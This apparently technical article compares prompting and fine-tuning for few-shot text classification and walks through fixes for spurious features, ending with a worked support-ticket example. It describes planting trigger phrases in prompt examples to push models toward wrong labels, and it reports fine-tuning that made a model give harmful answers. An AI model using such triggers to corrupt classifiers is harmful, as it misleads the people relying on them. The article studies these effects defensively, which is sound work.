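Other estimates of how many labelled examples a classifier needs vary just as much. According to *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026), Pecher and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models need about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, but can need thousands to beat a prompt without examples on two-label tasks. The paper also describes a study in which a simple classifier trained on 189 examples was more accurate than every large model prompted without examples.

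Some of this variation comes from how well the label names describe the task. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tests prompted decision models as replacements for the classifiers in 24 published papers. A prompt alone was good enough on about a quarter of the test sets, mostly those with one judgement per text and plain labels. Where it wasn't, the most common reason was that the label's name left out a convention the annotators had followed. With 500 labels, adjusting the questions and the model's probabilities closed most of the gap, and LoRA fine-tuning of an open model closed almost all of it.

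*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) gives an example of a model lacking a labeling convention. When sorting attacks by type without any examples, Gemini 3 Flash scored an F1 of 0.95 on bombings, almost the same as a fine-tuned BERT model for conflict texts (0.96). On the category "Unknown", Gemini scored 0.07 and the fine-tuned model 0.65. The word "unknown" doesn't indicate when a human coder would give up on choosing a type.

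Examples in the prompt can convey such conventions. For biomedical articles, *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) reports a large gain from a single example and little or no benefit from more than a few. Prompted models came close to conventionally trained classifiers but usually did not beat them. In experiments from *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022), choosing which texts to label also improved prompting, even with only 18 labels, but did not help fine-tuning.

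None of these comparisons shows that fine-tuning itself makes a model more prone to spurious features, because the prompted models were often much larger. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues removed this difference in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) by testing both methods on the same seven OPT models, which have 125 million to 30 billion weights. They either fine-tuned each model on 16 examples or put the 16 examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. They drew ten sets of examples and tested the models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

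Fine-tuning did about as well as prompting or better when the models were the same size. After training on RTE, a small inference dataset, fine-tuned models led on HANS by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and 11 points at 13 billion, but trailed by 2 points at 30 billion. After training on MNLI, they led by 9 and 8 points at the two smaller sizes and tied at 30 billion. Fine-tuning led partly because most of the smaller prompted models scored close to chance. Fine-tuning also failed on paraphrases, where only 10 of 70 models did better than always giving the same answer.

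Someone choosing a method today is often deciding whether to prompt a very large model or fine-tune a small one, so the comparison between models of unequal size is the relevant one. The results of Mosbach and colleagues suggest that the large model's advantage comes from its size.

### Shortcuts in the prompt's examples

A prompted model can also pick up a spurious feature from its examples. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four labelled examples and added a trigger to the end of the examples with one of the two labels. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They added the same trigger to test texts with the other label, so a model relying on the trigger would answer wrongly.

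The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and the change in percentage points when the trigger was present. CR is a set of product reviews.

| Model | SST-2: unaltered | Word | Sentence | CR: unaltered | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | −5.8 | −21.8 | 90.1% | −7.8 | −49.8 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | −0.8 | −27.4 | 89.3% | −3.8 | −58.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | −8.5 | −23.6 | 89.0% | −5.4 | −49.2 |
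| OPT 13B | 96.0% | −20.6 | −33.7 | 92.3% | −24.4 | −34.6 |

Two control tests support the conclusion that the models had linked the trigger to a label. Adding the trigger only to the prompt usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and adding it only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than four.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on such triggers. The single-word results support this mainly because the 13-billion-parameter model did much worse than the rest. But for the sentence trigger on product reviews, the largest model had the smallest drop. These models are old and small by current standards, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

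The number of examples containing the trigger mattered little. In a prompt with eight examples, putting the trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. Choosing examples that gave high accuracy on ordinary texts did not protect against the trigger. A prompt with no examples avoids this problem because it has no labelled examples in which a chance correlation could arise, but the model may still have spurious associations from pretraining.

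### Training with explanations

Labels don't show why an example belongs to a class, so one remedy is to add the reason to the training data. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a short explanation before giving its answer. For example, before choosing the more sensible of two sentences, the model learned to write that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather.

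Each training set with a spurious feature contained 500 examples selected for having one label and a cue, and 500 selected for having the other label and lacking the cue. The cues were text length, a present-tense verb, a plural first noun, and membership in a cluster of similar texts. The 500 test examples came from the original data, without this selection. The table gives accuracy. For training data with a cue, this is the average over the four cues.

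| Task | No cue: labels only | With explanations | Cue: labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sensible sentence (ComVE) | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Fact checking (CREAK) | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Offensive posts (SBIC) | 79.0% | 75.0% | 68.4% | 70.8% |

The method helped most where the model had relied heavily on the cue. On e-SNLI, the correlation between the cue and the model's predictions fell from 0.49 to 0.18. But when text length was the cue for offensive posts, explanations raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.4%.

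Part of the benefit doesn't depend on the content of the explanations. When Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between examples with the same label, so that they no longer fitted the text, accuracy still rose by 2.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 for the right explanations. People can also write just a few of the explanations and have a model generate the rest. When GPT-3 did this from ten human-written explanations, the gain was 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, slightly less than with human explanations. This procedure still used 1,000 labels, because GPT-3 was given the correct label for each explanation it wrote.

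The extra task of explaining can greatly reduce a small model's accuracy. Explanations lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model (2.7 billion weights) by 13.2 points when there was no cue and raised it by only 1.8 points when there was one. Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also warn that training a model to explain itself can make it less robust.

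The strength of the correlation raises a further doubt about using this method on small samples. In a test on e-SNLI, explanations began to help only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8. Suppose a training set has ten examples of each label, and a word occurs in *a* examples of one label and none of the other. The correlation is

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{a}{20-a}}.$$

In a balanced set of 20 examples, a word that appears in only one class has a correlation of 0.5 with the label if it is in four examples, and reaches 0.8 only if it is in eight. Most accidental predictors in a set of this size are therefore weaker than the cues the method worked against, though the threshold comes from a single cue and may differ for others.

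Marking relevant words takes less effort than writing explanations, but the results for text are inconsistent. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) added a penalty to the training loss when a model's attention in the last layer differed from human marks. Across four small models and 14 tasks, the average score improved in 27 of the 56 combinations, which is no better than chance. BERT's gains were the most consistent across random seeds, and its F1 rose by 14% on a task that involved recognising arguments about new topics.

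Marks may also be a poor use of annotators' time. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) tested extra training data made up of 99,125 short passages that justify a cancer diagnosis. The passages gave inconsistent results when data was limited, and smaller gains than additional labelled reports.

The best evidence for very small training sets comes from work on images. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained networks on 10 to 1,000 pictures in which a box marked the relevant part. Their method alternates between training the whole network on the labels and training an added layer to make the features of the full picture resemble those of the marked part alone.

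Average accuracy on new shapes that followed the same rule rose from 56% to 71% with ten pictures of triangles pointing up or down, and from 67% to 86% with 100. An older method that penalises sensitivity to the rest of the picture did little better than labels alone, and sometimes worse. A box around the tip of a triangle contains everything needed for the answer, but a few marked words often don't settle the meaning of a sentence.

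### Mixing counterexamples into the other examples

InterpoLated Learning, which Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) introduced in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, makes better use of counterexamples already in the training data. A deliberately weak model first learns the task. The examples it gets wrong count as the minority, on the theory that a weak model learns mostly shortcuts, and the rest count as the majority. During the main training, the method mixes the internal vector of each majority example, *x*ᵢ, with that of a random minority example with the same label, *x*ⱼ:

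$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j)$$

Here *f* is the part of the model that turns a text into a vector, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For instance, if most non-toxic comments in a dataset mention men, mixing in non-toxic comments that mention women makes "male" a less reliable sign of the label.

BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by only 0.3 points. On CivilComments, accuracy for the minority group rose from 63.5% to 73.9%. In the same experiments, Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, reached 72.3% on HANS and 69.8% for the minority group on CivilComments. Training took five hours instead of four.

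The method seems to have more effect on how much the model uses a shortcut than on whether the model's vectors contain it. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could extract word overlap from BERT's vectors. The score was 2.7 with the method and 2.9 without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.3.

They also report that the method is robust to wrong labels, but the comparison looks unreliable. After they corrupted 5% of the training labels, ordinary training scored 44.3% on CivilComments. That is worse than guessing on a two-label task, and 5% label noise should not lower accuracy that much.

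With 20 training texts, the method would have few useful examples. There may be no counterexample to mix in, and the weak model's few errors could be hard or mislabelled texts. The penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights, described earlier for word overlap, has better support for small training sets because Utama and colleagues tested it with as few as 16 examples per label.

### Blocking one direction of a LoRA update

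*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, a method that requires neither counterexamples nor knowledge of the spurious feature. It assumes that a spurious trait shared by the whole training set pushes the weights in one consistent direction, while learning the task pushes them in many different directions.

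The method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA as usual.
2. In each layer's update, find the strongest single pattern. It consists of a direction *v* that the layer detects in its input and a direction *u* that it adds to its output in response.
3. Discard this fine-tuned model and train again from the start, removing that pattern from every gradient *g*:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\,v)\,u v^\top$$

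For example, if *u* and *v* both point along the first coordinate, the method sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The new training run then cannot add anything along the blocked pattern, but whatever the pretrained model already had there remains. This is an advantage over deleting the pattern from the model's internal vectors, which could remove information the model needs for the task.

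Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three kinds of text generation. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Among coherent answers, 4.0% were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and none were with GRASP. The model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of cases with GRASP, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a small model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced the rate of harmful answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

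In the third test, they trained a small model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary training, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model's financial advice scored 0.77 after ordinary training and 0.99 after GRASP, both well below its score of 1.69 before fine-tuning. GRASP therefore reduced the damage to the advice but did not make the training worthwhile.

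The theory behind the method specifies when it should find the right pattern. Let *M* be the match between the pattern that GRASP finds and the true spurious one, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Then

$$M \ge 1 - \frac{2T}{S\sqrt{k}} - \frac{c\,\sigma}{S\sqrt{N}}.$$

*T* and *S* are the sizes of the average push from the task and from the spurious trait, *k* is the number of directions over which the task spreads, σ measures the variation between examples, *N* is the number of examples and *c* is a constant. The guarantee therefore requires a strong spurious trait, a varied task and many examples. Cutting the number of examples from 6,000 to 20 multiplies the last error term by √300, or about 17.

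Few-shot classification probably violates the other assumptions too. A word that occurs in four of 20 training texts is not a trait of the whole set. Choosing between two labels may also be simple enough to produce a dominant pattern of its own, in which case GRASP would block the task and leave the spurious feature alone. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend checking that the strongest pattern stands out from the next one, but this check cannot show whether the pattern belongs to the task or to the spurious trait.

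### Checking a classifier built from 20 support tickets

Suppose a software company wants to send urgent support tickets to staff on call. It has 20 labelled tickets, ten urgent and ten not, and 500 recent tickets without labels. About 30% of incoming tickets are urgent. The word "dashboard" occurs in four of the labelled tickets, all of them urgent. A word that occurs in four labelled tickets has about a 9% chance of appearing only in urgent tickets or only in non-urgent ones by luck, so a few words will probably do so.

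The developer starts with two baselines. Always answering "not urgent" scores 50% on the labelled tickets but 70% on incoming ones. A large model with a prompt that defines "urgent", for example as "the customer cannot work", gets 17 of the 20 labelled tickets right. To compare this with fine-tuning, the developer trains five models, each on 16 tickets, and tests each on the remaining four, so that every ticket is used for testing once. Together, the fine-tuned models get 16 of the 20 right.

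This difference of one ticket is too small to be meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58% to 92%. The prompt is the better starting point because it did about as well without training. But if the developer rewrites the prompt after reading its mistakes, the 20 tickets no longer give a fair estimate of its accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on the balance of labels. If the fine-tuned models got nine of the ten urgent tickets right and seven of the ten others, their expected accuracy on incoming tickets, 30% of which are urgent, is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70%, or 76%. This is only six points above the constant answer, though that would miss every urgent ticket. Comparing a classifier with baselines can show that it has learned little, but not which features a good one uses.

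The developer next checks whether the result depends on luck in training. They draw 16 of the 20 tickets ten times, train with three random seeds on each draw, and compare the 30 models' predictions on the unlabelled tickets. Two models that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors would agree on 68% of tickets. Much lower agreement means that a single model's predictions, and any explanation of them, are unreliable. The developer should also fix the training settings beforehand, because few-shot results look too good when researchers choose settings on a large labelled set that a real user would not have (*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, 2026).

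High agreement can be misleading. Two draws share about 13 tickets on average, so most of the models train on several of the same urgent tickets containing "dashboard" and may make the same mistake.

### Finding and testing suspect words

Attribution can suggest which words to test. The developer computes sampling Shapley scores for 200 unlabelled tickets and, across the tickets that contain a given word, counts how often it ranks in the top three. Counting only those tickets prevents common words from dominating the list. The developer does the same for models trained on shuffled labels.

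| Word | Models with true labels | Models with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| "down" | 70% | 15% |
| "dashboard" | 60% | 15% |
| "the" | 12% | 11% |

The scores for "the" are no higher than training on meaningless labels would produce. "Down" and "dashboard" both score clearly higher, and the developer has to judge that "down" is a sensible sign of an outage while "dashboard" is only the name of a page. For a model prompted with examples, masking words in those examples can also show which words the model relies on. Tang and colleagues found that this method gave their triggers high scores.

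This step can miss features that are not single words, such as a ticket's length, its tone or the absence of a greeting. Comparing attention entropy between the labels would not solve this problem, since text length alone can change the entropy.

To test "dashboard", the developer takes 60 unlabelled tickets that the model classifies as not urgent and adds the sentence "I am writing about the dashboard page" to each. The prediction changes to urgent for 21 of them. Any added sentence could affect the model, so the developer also tries the same sentence with "settings" in place of "dashboard", which changes only three predictions. The developer then replaces "dashboard" with "page" in tickets that the model classifies as urgent and counts how many predictions change to not urgent.

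Inserting a word shows whether it is enough to change a prediction, and deleting it shows whether the prediction depends on it. Deletion can miss a spurious feature when the same ticket contains another one, such as "widget", that supports the same label. Both tests cover only the words the developer suspects. Some edits also change how urgent a ticket really is, so someone should read the edited tickets.

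### A small challenge set and the next labels

To build a challenge set, the developer writes 25 tickets that mention the dashboard but are not urgent, such as "Could the dashboard have a dark theme?", and 25 urgent ones that don't mention it, such as "None of our shops can take card payments." The model gets 11 of the first group right and 21 of the second. The combined score of 64% would hide the problem, so the developer should report the groups separately.

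Fifty examples can be enough to identify large differences. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 examples, its accuracy on 50 random challenge examples correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy on the full challenge set over the course of training. But accuracy on a group of 25 has a standard error of up to 10 points, which is too large to distinguish two similar models. The person writing the tickets may also introduce new cues. For example, if every ticket in the first group ends with "no hurry", a model can pass by using that phrase. A second person should write some of the tickets, and none of them should go into the training data unless someone writes new ones for testing.

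The first labels to buy are for testing. With 100 random tickets, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, compared with about 17 for the original 20. The following rule then covers most cases:

- If the prompt is accurate enough on both labels and passes the insertion test, stop buying labels.
- If its errors follow a pattern, rewrite the definition of "urgent" or add a few examples to the prompt, then test again on tickets not used for the revision.
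- If the errors remain, buy training labels in random batches and compare a fine-tuned model with the prompt after each batch.
- If a suspect word still changes predictions, look at how the new labels divide the tickets that contain it.

In this example, "dashboard" occurs in a fifth of tickets, so a batch of 40 would contain about eight with the word. If the word is unrelated to urgency, about six of these should be non-urgent, and the developer can retrain with them as counterexamples and repeat the insertion test. All eight would be urgent by luck in fewer than one in 10,000 batches. If that happens, more tickets from the same source will not remove the correlation, and the developer has to find out whether dashboard faults really stop customers from working or the company collected its tickets in a biased way.

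Rare features can escape this rule. A word that occurs in 1% of tickets will appear in about one of 100 newly labeled tickets, too seldom to show whether its link to a label is accidental. The harm is small while the word stays rare, but it could grow quickly if, for example, the word names a product the company is about to launch.
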